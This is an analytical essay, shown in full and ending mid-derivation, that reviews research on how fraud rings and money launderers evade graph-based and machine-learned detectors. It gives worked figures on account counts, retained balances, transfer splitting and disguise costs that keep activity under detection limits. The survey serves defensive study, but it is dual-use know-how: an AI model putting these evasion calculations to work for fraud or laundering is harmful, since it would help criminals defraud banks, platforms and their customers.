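Hooi and colleagues write that FRAUDAR will detect any ring that exceeds the bound "without fail". Taken literally, this guarantees nothing, because no ring can exceed the bound, whether or not anyone catches it. The value of g comes from the same graph as the ring and is always at least half the highest score in it, so when a ring adds enough reviews to become the densest group, g has to rise too.

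The longer version contains a guarantee that does limit undetected rings. Hooi and colleagues prove that a ring with no member in the reported group can score at most twice as high as the densest group of honest nodes. The formula therefore holds for undetected rings if g is the score of that honest group, which a ring can't raise by adding fake reviews. The 0.25 in the example should be read as that score.

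Including at least one fraudulent node is a low standard, since a report could list one alongside hundreds of honest nodes. Hooi and colleagues also work out when FRAUDAR reports exactly the ring. Among other conditions, every member of the ring must belong to a more tightly linked group than any honest node does. They also prove that FRAUDAR's report will contain no members of the ring if none of them is even half as tightly linked, by this measure, as the best-linked honest nodes.

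The ceiling thus depends on honest users' behaviour. If the members of a large book club all review the same books, they may form the densest honest group on the site, and if their score doubles, the ring's allowance doubles too. An operator who recognises the book club can delete it from the graph and run FRAUDAR again, so that the next-densest honest group sets the limit. Someone has to check each report to do this, but that is necessary anyway because FRAUDAR reports a group even when there is no fraud.

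Hooi and colleagues did such a check for Twitter, running FRAUDAR on a 2009 graph with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It reported a block in which 4,031 accounts followed 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible links present. They then examined 125 random accounts from each side of the block, mixed with accounts from outside it so that the labellers didn't know which were which.

| Accounts | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
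|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Outside accounts with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Random outside accounts | 12% |

People also delete accounts for innocent reasons, so what the accounts had posted is better evidence. Among the followers in the block, 41% had advertised one of two services that sell followers, and so had 26% of the accounts they followed. Hardly any accounts in the comparison groups had. This is good evidence that customers of such services created the block. It does not justify suspending every account in the block, since more than four in ten of the followers showed no sign of fraud. It also does not test the bound, because the block contains 68% of its possible links, which is far above the density at which detection would be in doubt.

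### Using more accounts

A ring can deliver more reviews and still stay under the limit by getting more accounts. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with 500 products.

| Accounts | Most fake reviews | Share of possible links | Reviews per account | Reviews per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,280 | 5.1% | 25.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 3.2% | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5,700 | 1.1% | 5.7 | 11.4 |
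| 5,000 | 25,300 | 1.0% | 5.1 | 50.7 |

Going from 50 accounts to 100 gains the ring only a quarter more reviews. But a ring with 5,000 accounts can give every customer about 50 reviews, and the formula doesn't limit how large the ring can grow. If the ring uses each account for a single review, it has fewer links than nodes, so its score stays below 1 even without the weights, however many reviews it places. FRAUDAR limits how many reviews a ring can place from each account, and the cost to the ring depends on the price of accounts. Market research cited by Hooi and colleagues put the price of 1,000 Twitter followers at 20 to 100 dollars, or 2 to 10 cents each, which suggests that fake accounts were cheap.

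Other graph detectors have the same weakness. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (Shah, Beutel and colleagues, 2014) studied spectral detectors such as SpokEn, which summarise a graph by its strongest patterns and ignore the rest. A pattern's strength is measured by its singular value. If s accounts all follow the same c customers and have no other links, their pattern has a singular value of √(cs). In the Twitter graph, the 50th largest singular value was about 960. A ring of 960 accounts could therefore all follow the same 960 customers, over 900,000 follows in total, without appearing among the top 50 patterns.

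If the ring spreads the same follows evenly over a larger number of accounts f, the strength falls to s√(c/f), so using four times as many accounts halves it. These results give a minimum for what an attacker can get away with, while FRAUDAR's bound gives a maximum. Shah and colleagues used them to design a complementary detector, fBox, which flags accounts that barely appear in the summary compared with others that have as many links. When they checked a sample of the 1% of Twitter accounts that stood out most in this way, at least 93% looked suspicious. fBox may therefore flag a ring that stays small to avoid another detector.

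Real fraudsters do spread their links. *FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo that used 3 million fake accounts to promote only 20 customers, with a different set of followers for each. In a smaller example from the paper, 100 accounts write 3,000 reviews of 50 products, and then 200 accounts write the same number. The paper's measure of density falls from 0.134 to 0.049. This measure exaggerates the benefit to the ring, because it counts pairs of accounts as possible links even though accounts can't review each other. FRAUDAR divides the number of reviews by the number of nodes (accounts plus products), so doubling the accounts cuts the ring's unweighted score by 40%, from 3,000/150 = 20 to 3,000/250 = 12.

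Ban and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by adding a ring of 200 accounts and 50 products to Amazon reviews of office products and varying how many of the 50 products each account reviewed. FRAUDAR's accuracy dropped sharply as this number fell, even without camouflage.

Their own detector, FraudTrap, compares products instead of looking for dense blocks. It measures the similarity of two products as the number of users who reviewed both, divided by the number who reviewed either. Honest products rarely share many reviewers, but the products a ring promotes do because the ring reuses its accounts. When the ring in the example doubles its accounts, the average similarity of its products halves but stays far above normal. In the Amazon test, FraudTrap still had an F-measure of 0.97 when each account reviewed only a tenth of the ring's products.

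FraudTrap's advantage over FRAUDAR was much smaller on reviews that the experimenters hadn't planted. Ban and colleagues tested both detectors on three sets of Yelp reviews with labels for fake ones. They scored how well each detector ranked restaurants with many fake reviews above the others, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The detectors tied at 0.99 on one set, and FraudTrap led by 0.86 to 0.85 and by 0.78 to 0.75 on the others. FraudTrap also shares FRAUDAR's basic limitation, because a ring that never uses an account for more than one customer creates no similarity to find.

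### Following money through a bank

FRAUDAR can score a graph of transfers as well as one of reviews, but it scores only one step at a time. Launderers usually move money in several steps, from source accounts through middle accounts to destinations. *FlowScope* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) scores the whole route. It relies on launderers wanting to empty the middle accounts quickly, since the bank may freeze any money left in them.

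For each middle account i in a suspected group S, FlowScope adds up the money that arrives from the group and the money that goes on to the group. Let fᵢ be the smaller of these two amounts and qᵢ the larger. The group's score is

g(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ [fᵢ − λ(qᵢ − fᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the middle accounts. Here λ has nothing to do with the λ in FRAUDAR. It is a penalty for money that comes in but doesn't go on, or the reverse, and Li and colleagues set it to 4. If a middle account receives 100,000 dollars and passes on all of it, it adds 100,000 to the sum. If it passes on 90,000, it adds 90,000 − 4 × 10,000 = 50,000, and if it passes on 80,000, it adds nothing. The penalty keeps the scores of honest customers low, because they rarely pass on everything they receive. Splitting the transfers, as in structuring, doesn't affect the score, because FlowScope uses the total that each account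 sends to each other one.

FlowScope searches for the best group in much the same way as FRAUDAR, by removing the weakest account again and again. Li and colleagues use this to derive a ceiling on the average amount that a ring can launder per account without detection:

amount per account ≤ [ (|S′|/|M′|) × g + λε ] / (1 − λη).

As before, g is the score of the group that the detector reports. S′ is the set of accounts left just before FlowScope first removes a member of the best group, and M′ is the set of middle accounts in S′. ε is the largest amount that any laundering account exchanges with outsiders as camouflage. η is the money left in the middle accounts (or missing from them), as a share of the money that passes through.

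The denominator comes from the score. If a ring passes F through its middle accounts and leaves ηF behind, the sum in its score is F − ληF, or F(1 − λη). The more the ring leaves behind, the more it can move at the same score. The table shows the factor by which this raises the ceiling when λ is 4.

| η | Share of incoming money left behind | Ceiling multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.25 |
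| 10% | 9.1% | 1.67 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 5 |
| 24% | 19.4% | 25 |
| 25% | 20.0% | no ceiling |

If the ceiling is 1 million dollars per account for a ring that leaves no money behind, it is 5 million for a ring that leaves a sixth of the incoming money, and there is no ceiling for one that leaves a fifth. Li and colleagues chose λ on the assumption that launderers can't afford to leave more than a fifth, but offer no evidence for this. The launderer loses the money left behind only if the bank freezes it, so the cost depends on how likely a freeze is and how long the money must stay in the accounts.

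A lower λ would make this kind of evasion more expensive. With a λ of 1, leaving a fifth of the money behind would raise the ceiling by only a third. Li and colleagues found that accuracy changed little over what they call a reasonable range of λ, so a bank may be able to lower it. But a lower λ also raises the scores of honest accounts that keep part of what they receive, which could cause more false positives or raise g.

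The ceiling is looser than FRAUDAR's in two other respects. Camouflage helps the ring, because every extra dollar in ε raises the limit by 4 dollars per account before the division. The guarantee about the reported group is also weaker. FRAUDAR always finds a group with at least half the best score, whereas FlowScope's guarantee depends on |S′|/|M′|, which varies between runs. If only a tenth of the accounts in S′ are middle accounts, this ratio multiplies g by 10. Li and colleagues argue that the ratio can't become very large in practice, but they don't prove a fixed limit. And since g comes from data that include the laundering, a bank that wants a ceiling on undetected rings again has to know how dense its honest flows are.

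### How much money the detector needs to see

Li and colleagues tested FlowScope on a week of transfers from an unnamed bank in August 2017, with about 44 million links between 6 million accounts. The bank had identified one laundering group, in which 4 source accounts sent money through 12 middle accounts to 2 destinations. One of the middle accounts had received about 452 million yuan and sent on nearly all of it. To see how early each detector would have flagged the group, they scaled its transfers down and gradually increased them again. FlowScope reached the same accuracy as the other detectors with about 10% less money transferred, and it was the only one to identify exactly the right accounts.

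Because one group is little evidence, they also planted artificial rings of 15 accounts in the bank's data and in older data from a Czech bank. The table gives the smallest total, in millions of dollars, above which each detector kept an F-measure of at least 0.9. The first column shows how many of the 15 accounts were sources, middle accounts and destinations.

| Ring | FlowScope | SpokEn | FRAUDAR |
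|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed bank, 5-9-1 | 132 | 154 | never |
| Unnamed bank, 5-5-5 | 84 | 116 | never |
| Unnamed bank, 7-5-3 | 76 | 122 | 180 |
| Czech bank, 5-9-1 | 0.40 | 1.71 | never |
| Czech bank, 5-5-5 | 0.24 | 1.23 | never |
| Czech bank, 7-5-3 | 0.24 | 1.46 | never |

SpokEn was the strongest rival in every row, and FlowScope beat it each time, by a wide margin at the Czech bank. A launderer can still hide far more in a bank where honest customers also move large sums. At the larger bank, a ring of 15 accounts could launder up to 76 million dollars in a week, or 5 million per account, before FlowScope reliably identified it. At the Czech bank, which had far fewer accounts and transfers, the equivalent was 16,000 dollars per account.

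Using more accounts also helps launderers avoid detection. When the experimenters spread a fixed sum across more and more accounts at the larger bank, FlowScope stayed accurate up to 75 or 90 accounts, depending on the type of ring. The limit for the best competing detector was 45 to 54 accounts.

These tests leave out the evasion that the theory shows to be most effective. The middle accounts in the artificial rings passed on everything they received, so η was practically zero. The results therefore don't show how much money a ring could launder if those accounts kept a tenth or a fifth of what they received.

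Money still in an account when the data end counts as left behind, even if it moves on a day later. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2022) address this in *MonLAD* by tracking each account continuously and counting how often it fills and empties. An account that keeps a small residue still counts as empty. They describe the largest residue allowed as both the detector's maximum tolerance and the fraudster's minimum cost, because a launderer must leave more than that every time to avoid being counted.

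### Why it is harder to multiply the exits

If rings can escape these limits by adding accounts, how much they can do depends heavily on which accounts are cheap. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) proposes a "fraudster's trilemma", in which an organised group can't have large scale, low cost and widely dispersed cash-out all at once. He and Loh work at the ride-hailing company Grab, where fraudsters have to cash out through drivers or merchants. A script can open thousands of user accounts, and the cost of each one falls as the number grows. But every merchant account, bank card or recruited helper needs a real identity that passes a check, so the hundredth costs at least as much as the first.

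The trilemma is an economic argument, not a theorem, but it fits earlier research on cybercrime. He and Loh cite a study that found a few banks processed the vast majority of purchases from spam advertisements, although the spammers could easily replace their websites.

Their detector looks for drivers or merchants whose customers share a suspicious feature unusually often. The feature can be weak evidence by itself, such as the use of a discount code. If a share p of all trips have the feature, and a driver with t trips has it in a share r of them, the driver's score is roughly

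z = (r − p) / √(p(1 − p)/t).

Another adjustment lowers the scores of drivers with few trips. The highest score in quiet periods was about 20 to 30, so He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40.

A driver's number of trips, t, also limits how high this score can go. Suppose that 10% of all trips use a discount code. If all of a driver's trips use one, the score is 3√t, which reaches 40 at about 178 trips. A driver with fewer trips than that in the period the detector covers can't raise an alarm, even if every trip is fraudulent. A ring whose drivers made no honest trips would need over 560 drivers to make 100,000 fraudulent trips without raising an alarm.

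Camouflage works here, unlike against FRAUDAR, because honest trips lower r. A driver with 10,000 trips can have about 1,200 more discounted trips than normal before the score reaches 40, but doubling that surplus takes four times as many trips. He and Loh acknowledge that fraudsters can dilute the signal this way or avoid the feature altogether, but argue that either would reduce their profits. They therefore think a company can publish how the detector works, whereas the banks' alert thresholds for cash have to stay secret.

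In late 2025, thousands of fake accounts at Grab used discount codes to pay for trips with colluding drivers. On one day at the height of the attack, only 16% of the users with a discounted trip were confirmed fraudsters. Among users whose drivers scored above 10, 91% were confirmed fraudsters, and this group included nearly all the fraudsters. Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 increased that share to 94% but missed about a tenth of the fraudsters, who had used drivers with lower scores. Grab eventually confirmed a few hundred colluding drivers, and spreading the cash-out over more of them had evidently helped the fraudsters a little.

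The exits were more concentrated in an earlier case, in which fraudsters loaded money from stolen cards and spent it at fewer than ten merchants. Using signs of device tampering as the feature, the detector flagged seven merchants and 466 of their users. The police's list included 81 of those users. He and Loh checked 20 of the others about 15 months later and found that Grab had closed all 20 accounts. The detector found every fraudster on the list whose device showed signs of tampering, but 44% of those on the list had devices without such signs.

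Both cases come from one company and involve attacks that somebody noticed, so they may leave out rings that dispersed their cash-out well enough to escape notice. He and Loh tested their detector and FRAUDAR on artificial rings of 200 accounts and 200 products placed among Amazon reviews. Both detectors failed almost completely when the ring filled only 2% of its possible links, which is 800 fake reviews, or four per account.

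The trilemma also depends on identity checks at the exit. He and Loh expect it to weaken where fraudsters can cash out through cryptocurrency services with lax controls or by automatically reselling digital goods, because extra exits are then cheap too.

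## When does disguising a fraud cost more than it earns?

Some details of a payment cost more to change than others, just as merchant accounts cost a fraud ring more than user accounts do. A thief who wants to disguise a payment will look for the change that lowers the detector's score most per dollar.

Researchers first worked out this trade-off for spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models filtering as a game in which the filter's owner incurs costs for mistakes and for measuring each feature of a message, and the spammer incurs a cost for each change to the message. The paper calculates the spammer's best response to a standard filter, and then how the filter should change if its owner expects that response.

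This assumes that the spammer knows how the filter works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how well an attacker can do by trial and error, learning only whether each attempt gets through. Their main result concerns linear detectors, which multiply each feature of the input by a fixed weight and add up the results:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ and moves the score by |wᵢ|, then taking one point off the score costs aᵢ/|wᵢ|. The cheapest disguise uses only the feature with the lowest ratio (provided the attacker can change it far enough), and its cost is

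(S(x) − T) × the lowest aᵢ/|wᵢ|.

Suppose a transfer scores 4 points above the threshold. Each day the thief waits lowers the score by 1 point and costs 10 dollars. Each small, honest-looking payment lowers it by half a point and costs 2 dollars, or 4 dollars a point. The cheapest disguise is therefore eight small payments, for 16 dollars.

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get close to this minimum without knowing the weights. If the features are continuous and the attacker has one example that passes, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as they like, and the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are all yes-or-no and cost the same to change, the attacker can find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum.

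This is a guarantee for the attacker, the reverse of an evasion bound. Even the minimum cost of evasion may exceed what the fraud is worth. The guarantee also assumes that attempts carry no penalty. A spammer can test messages on their own mailbox, but a thief who tests a bank's detector has to send transfers, and the bank may freeze the account after any of them.

### A fixed budget or a profit

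According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers mostly stopped considering the attacker's costs after discovering that tiny changes to a picture could fool image classifiers. They began instead to limit the mathematical distance between the attacker's altered numbers and the originals.

Distance can be a poor guide to what a change costs, as an example from the paper's tests on loan applications shows. Applicants can raise their credit score by "piggybacking", which means paying someone with a better score to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs 10,000 dollars and moves the score halfway to its maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ therefore costs

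10,000 × log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − x′)] dollars.

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. A distance limit of 0.1 would forbid the first change, which is five times as large, and allow the second.

Kireev and colleagues define two attackers in terms of cost. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning the original fraud x into the disguised version x′, and g(x) the gain if the fraud succeeds. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε and will use any disguise that gets past the detector with

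c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A utility-bounded attacker wants a profit of at least τ from every attack:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If the disguise doesn't change the gain, the second condition is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so the utility-bounded attacker's budget grows with the size of the fraud. Suppose a disguise requires a different type of card, which costs 20 dollars. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of 10 dollars won't buy the card even to steal 2,000 dollars. One with a budget of 30 dollars will buy it even to steal 15. A utility-bounded attacker who only wants to break even will buy it whenever the fraud is worth at least 20 dollars.

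### How often evasion paid

Kireev and colleagues tested these attackers on about 3,400 Twitter accounts, 600,000 payments and 300,000 home-loan applications. They trained three kinds of detector: logistic regression, which is linear; XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; and TabNet, a neural network for tables of data. The attacker could see the detector's score for any input, which is more than Lowd and Meek's attacker could see.

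The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three detectors. It counts only cases that the detector had classified correctly before the disguise.

| Limit on the attacker | Twitter bots | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | 80% (1,000 dollars) | 45% (10 dollars) |
| Larger budget | 85% (10,000 dollars) | 57% (30 dollars) |
| Each attack must pay for itself | 22% | 56% |
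| Unlimited money | 87% | 68% |

Most of the Twitter bots could evade detection for less than $1,000, but for most of them the attacker would have had to spend more on likes, retweets and other activity than the bot would bring in.

For card fraud, the need to break even seems to have stopped almost no attackers. The success rate drops from 68% to 56% when attacks must make a profit, but the 68% is probably an error or a quirk of the search. The attacker can change only three features, which together cost 20.30 dollars, so unlimited money buys no more disguises than a budget of 30 dollars. When Kireev and colleagues ran wider searches with unlimited money, about 56% of attacks succeeded. A budget of 10 dollars rules out a new card, so the 45% of attackers who succeeded with it spent at most 30 cents each, on a different device type or email domain.

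With a fixed budget, the average successful card fraud earned between about 10 and 125 dollars after costs, depending on the detector. Profit was highest against TabNet, which nearly every fraud could evade. For home loans, the average profit was between 400,000 and 600,000 dollars, counting the whole loan as profit. An applicant who repays any of the loan earns less.

On card payments, the attack success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression than against TabNet. But logistic regression was also the least accurate detector, classifying 62% of cases correctly, compared with 77% for TabNet and 83% for XGBoost. The attack success rate excludes frauds that the detector missed even without a disguise, so a detector can look hard to evade while missing many frauds.

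### Defending against the wrong attacker

The surest defence against disguise is to ignore every feature the attacker can change. Doing so lowered accuracy by 7 points on card payments, but only from 77.5% to 77.3% on Twitter. On home loans, where applicants could change 28 of the 33 features, accuracy fell from 68% to 55.6%, not far above guessing.

A less drastic defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on disguised examples. At each step, the training program searches for the affordable change that would most increase the detector's error, then trains the detector on the changed example. A full search at every step would take too long, because each one needs thousands of calls to the detector. Kireev and colleagues therefore make the search much faster by allowing changes that are impossible in reality, such as a device that is partly an iPhone and partly an Android phone.

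The defender has to choose which attacker to train against. When the defender trained against an attacker with a fixed budget, actual attackers with fixed budgets did well only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. Overestimating an attacker's costs is therefore dangerous, while underestimating them is safe but may reduce accuracy more than necessary.

Training against a fixed budget worked less well when the attacker wanted a profit. On card payments it helped, but by the time the assumed budget reached 30 dollars, the detector had lost so much accuracy that ignoring the three features would have been better. On home loans it hardly helped, and with some settings the average profit per successful attack went up. Part of that increase may have come from the defence stopping small attacks but not large ones, since someone who stands to gain 500,000 dollars can easily spend more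 than an assumed budget of 4,000.

Training the detector against a profit-seeking attacker worked better than this when the attacker wanted a profit, and about as well when the attacker had a fixed budget. The training concentrates on the cases worth most to the attacker and can leave out small ones. On home loans, a detector trained only against attackers who wanted a profit of at least a million dollars cut the attack success rate by 40% without losing accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend this defence when the attacker's aims are unknown. But its results became unpredictable when they let the attacker change the payment amount as well, and some detectors trained against attackers seeking larger profits then resisted attacks better than those trained against attackers seeking smaller ones.

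### Disguised transfers at a real bank

A thief who sends transfers from a customer's account has less control over the detector's inputs than the attackers in these tests. The bank's detector uses features such as the customer's total spending over the past 30 days, which depend mostly on what the customer has already done. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested evasion under this restriction, using about a million real transfers from a banking group. The group had removed all known frauds from the data, so Carminati and colleagues added artificial ones designed with the bank's experts.

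Carminati and colleagues tested six fraud detectors against an attacker who has access to the victim's account, a month of its history, and an old set of transfers obtained from the bank. The attacker trains a stand-in detector on the old transfers and sends only the transfers that the stand-in accepts. Each of the six detectors flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, since that is about as many as a bank's staff can check.

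According to their summary, between 60% and 100% of the fraudulent transfers evaded detection, depending on the detector, although the lowest single result was 45%. The table covers the most ambitious plan, five transfers of 15,000 euros from each of 320 customers, or 24 million euros in total. The first two columns of figures give the share of transfers missed, and the third gives the share of victims for whom the detector flagged at least one transfer. All three are for an attacker who knows nothing about the bank's detector. The ordinary frauds in the first column come from a separate test.

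| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Disguised frauds missed | Victims with an alarm | Stolen without knowledge (million euros) | Stolen with full knowledge (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 62% | 68% | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 13% | 88% | 22% | 14.0 | 18.2 |
| XGBoost | 6% | 87% | 26% | 13.4 | 17.6 |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98% | 5% | 16.2 | 23.2 |
| Active learning | 10% | 84% | 36% | 11.8 | 6.6 |
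| BankSealer | 89% | 75% | 26% | 11.7 | 5.3 |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The active-learning system adds feedback from analysts. The banking group actually used BankSealer.

Logistic regression was the easiest detector to evade here, but in the card-fraud tests it was much harder to evade than TabNet. Part of the reason is that Carminati and colleagues count every fraud that gets through, including those that would have passed without a disguise, and logistic regression missed more than half of the ordinary frauds. BankSealer missed more of the ordinary frauds than of the disguised ones, so its results are weak evidence of what a disguise is worth. The random forest gives the clearest evidence that disguise works, because it caught 96% of ordinary frauds but only 38% of disguised ones.

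Splitting the theft into smaller transfers left the attacker worse off against the random forest. The detector raised an alarm for 93% of victims with 20 transfers of 2,500 euros per victim, compared with 68% with the five larger transfers. The series evidently showed up in the features that add up recent activity, and each extra transfer was another chance to be caught.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can use an exact copy as the stand-in, and so never sets off an alarm. Against the random forest, however, this attacker could place only 32% of the planned transfers and gave up about two-thirds of the 24 million euros. With three of the six detectors, the bank lost more to the attacker who knew nothing, because that attacker took risks that the other refused, and some of them succeeded. The full-knowledge figures therefore measure one very cautious strategy and are not a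 bound on what the bank can lose, although Carminati and colleagues describe them as one.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what an alarm costs the thief. Let p be the chance that a transfer passes, g the amount and L the loss if the bank flags it, including any risk of prison. Ignoring other costs, the transfer is worth making if

p × g > (1 − p) × L.

If the random forest misses 62% of fraudulent transfers and each transfer is 15,000 euros, the attack is profitable as long as an alarm costs the thief less than about 24,500 euros. With logistic regression, which misses 98%, that limit rises to 735,000 euros. A thief who loses only a cheap recipient account would go ahead in both cases, while one who faces arrest might not. Carminati and colleagues think the risk of detection makes the attack unattractive against a random forest, and they point out that thieves would find it very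 hard to get a bank's data. Their attacker trained on data from the same bank, and they didn't test whether another bank's data would work.

### Training on artificial frauds

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, ran the attack for two months against 30 customers. Undetected frauds now entered the bank's training data as honest transfers, so the detector gradually learned to accept them and the attacker stole more each time, which is called poisoning. Attackers who didn't know the detector stole between 42,000 and 388,000 euros on average, and the detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims. These attackers had to discard about nine in ten of the transfers they considered because their own stand-in for the detector rejected them.

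The defence makes disguised frauds before the attacker does. The program picks real, honest transfers and keeps their amounts and times, which an attacker can imitate. It then changes the details an attacker can't easily copy, such as the recipient's account and the connection. If the current detector accepts the result, the program labels it "fraud", adds it to the training data and retrains the detector.

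When the attacker lacked full knowledge, the defence almost completely stopped the attack on XGBoost, and the random forest protected at least 95% of victims. The defence also generally cut losses by between 18% and 84% against attackers who knew everything, including the defence itself. The exception was the active-learning system, which benefited less and in some tests did worse than without the defence.

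The defence raised the number of false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. XGBoost already flagged about 5% of honest transfers, because Paladini and colleagues chose detectors that miss fewer frauds but raise more false alarms. An increase in that range would bring the rate to between 5.7% and 9.1%. A bank that can check only 1% of its transfers, as in the earlier study, couldn't follow up most of those alerts. The results therefore show that the defence can work for a bank with plenty of staff or automatic checks, but they don't show how well it would work at a stricter threshold.

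### Rerouting money past a learned graph detector

Banks can also train a neural network on the graph of transfers to learn which patterns suggest laundering. These graph neural networks lack the guarantees of FRAUDAR or FlowScope, so researchers have to measure how easily launderers can evade them. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* for networks that treat every transfer as a separate link, even when several transfers connect the same two accounts.

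Heijmans and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector completely and can redirect laundering transfers to other criminal accounts. The attacker can't change the sender, amount or time of a transfer, and can't alter honest payments or add new ones. The researchers ran the attack on two sets of artificial bank data from IBM, in which about one transfer in 1,000 or one in 2,000 is laundering. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the detector can find most of the laundering without raising many false alarms.

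Redirecting up to 5% of the laundering transfers lowered this measure by less than 5%. Redirecting half lowered it by up to a fifth, and by about 24% for a second type of network on one of the data sets. Random redirection lowered it much less, so the attacker has to choose the new routes carefully as well as change many of them.

Adversarial training removed most of the attack's effect. Heijmans and colleagues trained the detector on graphs in which the attack had redirected 20% of the laundering transfers. Even when the attacker then redirected half, the measure fell only about as much as it had under random redirection without the defence. Performance on unaltered data changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Training against a less realistic attacker, who could redirect anybody's payments, lowered that performance by 2 to 6.5 points.

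The attacker still has unrealistic freedom to redirect transfers. On the first data set, the attacker could choose among 6,357 criminal accounts to redirect 1,611 transfers, as though every launderer in the data belonged to the same organisation. The attack also sets no penalty for redirecting a transfer and doesn't check that the money still reaches its intended recipients. An account can keep sending money that it no longer receives. A real launderer would have fewer routes to choose from and would have to repair the rest of the chain, so they would probably have to give up more to evade this detector than the test suggests.

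### How much depends on the simulation

Artificial data can also make a detector seem better than it is. In *TransXion*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that most simulated laundering follows a few fixed templates, which a detector can learn to recognise without learning much about laundering. They built a program that alters laundering schemes by adding intermediaries, splitting or merging accounts, and adjusting amounts and times. A detector scores each altered scheme, and the program learns which changes lower the score.

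They tested it on AMLworld, the IBM data that Heijmans and colleagues used. The average precision of a graph neural network, a measure similar to the area under the precision–recall curve, fell from 0.64 to 0.51. It fell to 0.43 when a different kind of detector, based on decision trees, guided the changes. As in the bank tests, an attacker could learn to evade one detector by practising on another. The changes were less reliable when a language model made them without this feedback. They lowered the graph network's average precision to 0.54 but made the laundering slightly easier for XGBoost to find.

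The choice of data affected the results even more than the attack did. The same kind of graph network had an average precision of 0.99 on one public set of simulated transfers, 0.64 on AMLworld and 0.29 on the set that Chen and colleagues created. Their set is simulated too, so the lowest figure isn't necessarily the most realistic. The results vary so much that a bank can't use any of them to predict how much laundering its own detector would miss. Comparisons within one data set are more reliable, such as the finding that carefully chosen routes do more damage than random ones.

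Invented prices affect some conclusions more than others. For card fraud, Kireev and colleagues could have underestimated the cost of changing the device type and email domain by a factor of 100, and the disguise would still cost only $30. That is well below the average profit of $125 from evading TabNet, so the conclusion that these features offer little protection seems safe. The result for Twitter bots is much less reliable because it measures a bot's gain by its number of followers, in effect valuing each follower at $1. Hooi and colleagues cited market research that put the price of a follower at 2 to 10 cents. At that value, far fewer than 22% of the attacks would have paid for themselves, unless the bots' owners had a more profitable use for them than selling follows.

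## Is there a general law for how much can be hidden in normal variation?

The tests on card payments and bank transfers measured particular attacks on particular detectors. Statisticians can sometimes prove a limit that holds for any detector, because it depends only on how much honest activity varies. Under the right conditions, the total amount a thief can hide grows with the square root of time, so someone who steals for 100 times as long can hide only 10 times as much.

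Suppose a shop's daily takings vary independently around a known average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars. The cashier may be stealing. After n days, the owner has to decide from the record whether these are normal takings or normal takings minus stolen money.

The owner can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the chance of accusing an honest cashier (a false positive) and β the chance of missing a thief. An owner who ignores the record and accuses 30% of cashiers at random has an α of 30% and a β of 70%. Accusing any other share at random also gives α + β = 1, so a detector is useful only if it gets the sum below 1.

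How far below depends on the total variation distance, V. For any alarm rule, take the chance of an alarm when there is theft and subtract the chance of an alarm when there is none. V is the largest difference that any rule can achieve. It is 0 if theft leaves the record looking exactly like a normal one, and 1 if the two never look alike. It follows that for every detector

α + β ≥ 1 − V,

and the best possible test reaches this limit. If V is 0.1, an owner who accepts a 1% chance of accusing an honest cashier has at most an 11% chance of catching a dishonest one.

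V is awkward to calculate for long records, so researchers usually start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. For each possible record, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under normal conditions than under theft, and then average this over the records that an honest shop would produce. When days are independent, the divergence of the whole record is simply the sum of the daily divergences. A result called Pinsker's inequality then limits V:

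V ≤ √(D/2).

### Where the square root comes from

Assume that honest takings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the cashier takes the same amount δ every day. If x is the difference between a day's takings and the average, the logarithm for that day is

[(x + δ)² − x²] / (2σ²) = (2xδ + δ²) / (2σ²).

On honest days x averages zero, which leaves a daily divergence of δ²/(2σ²). Over n days D is nδ²/(2σ²), and Pinsker's inequality gives

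V ≤ δ√n / (2σ).

A cashier who wants to keep every detector within ε of guessing can therefore take δ = 2σε/√n a day, or 2σε√n over n days. If σ is 1,000 dollars and ε is 0.1, the cashier can take 20 dollars a day for 100 days (2,000 dollars in total) or 2 dollars a day for 10,000 days (20,000 dollars in total).

The square root comes from the square in the divergence. If the cashier halves the daily theft, each day provides a quarter as much evidence. The cashier can steal for four times as long before the same total evidence accumulates, and ends up with twice as much money.

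So far this is a guarantee for the thief. The evasion bound comes from a test that the owner can run, which is to add up the takings. Good and bad days partly cancel, so the sum of n honest days has a standard deviation of only σ√n, or 10,000 dollars over 100 days. The stolen money lowers the sum by its full amount, however the cashier spreads it over the days. If the owner sets the threshold halfway between the sums expected with and without the theft, both mistakes are equally likely:

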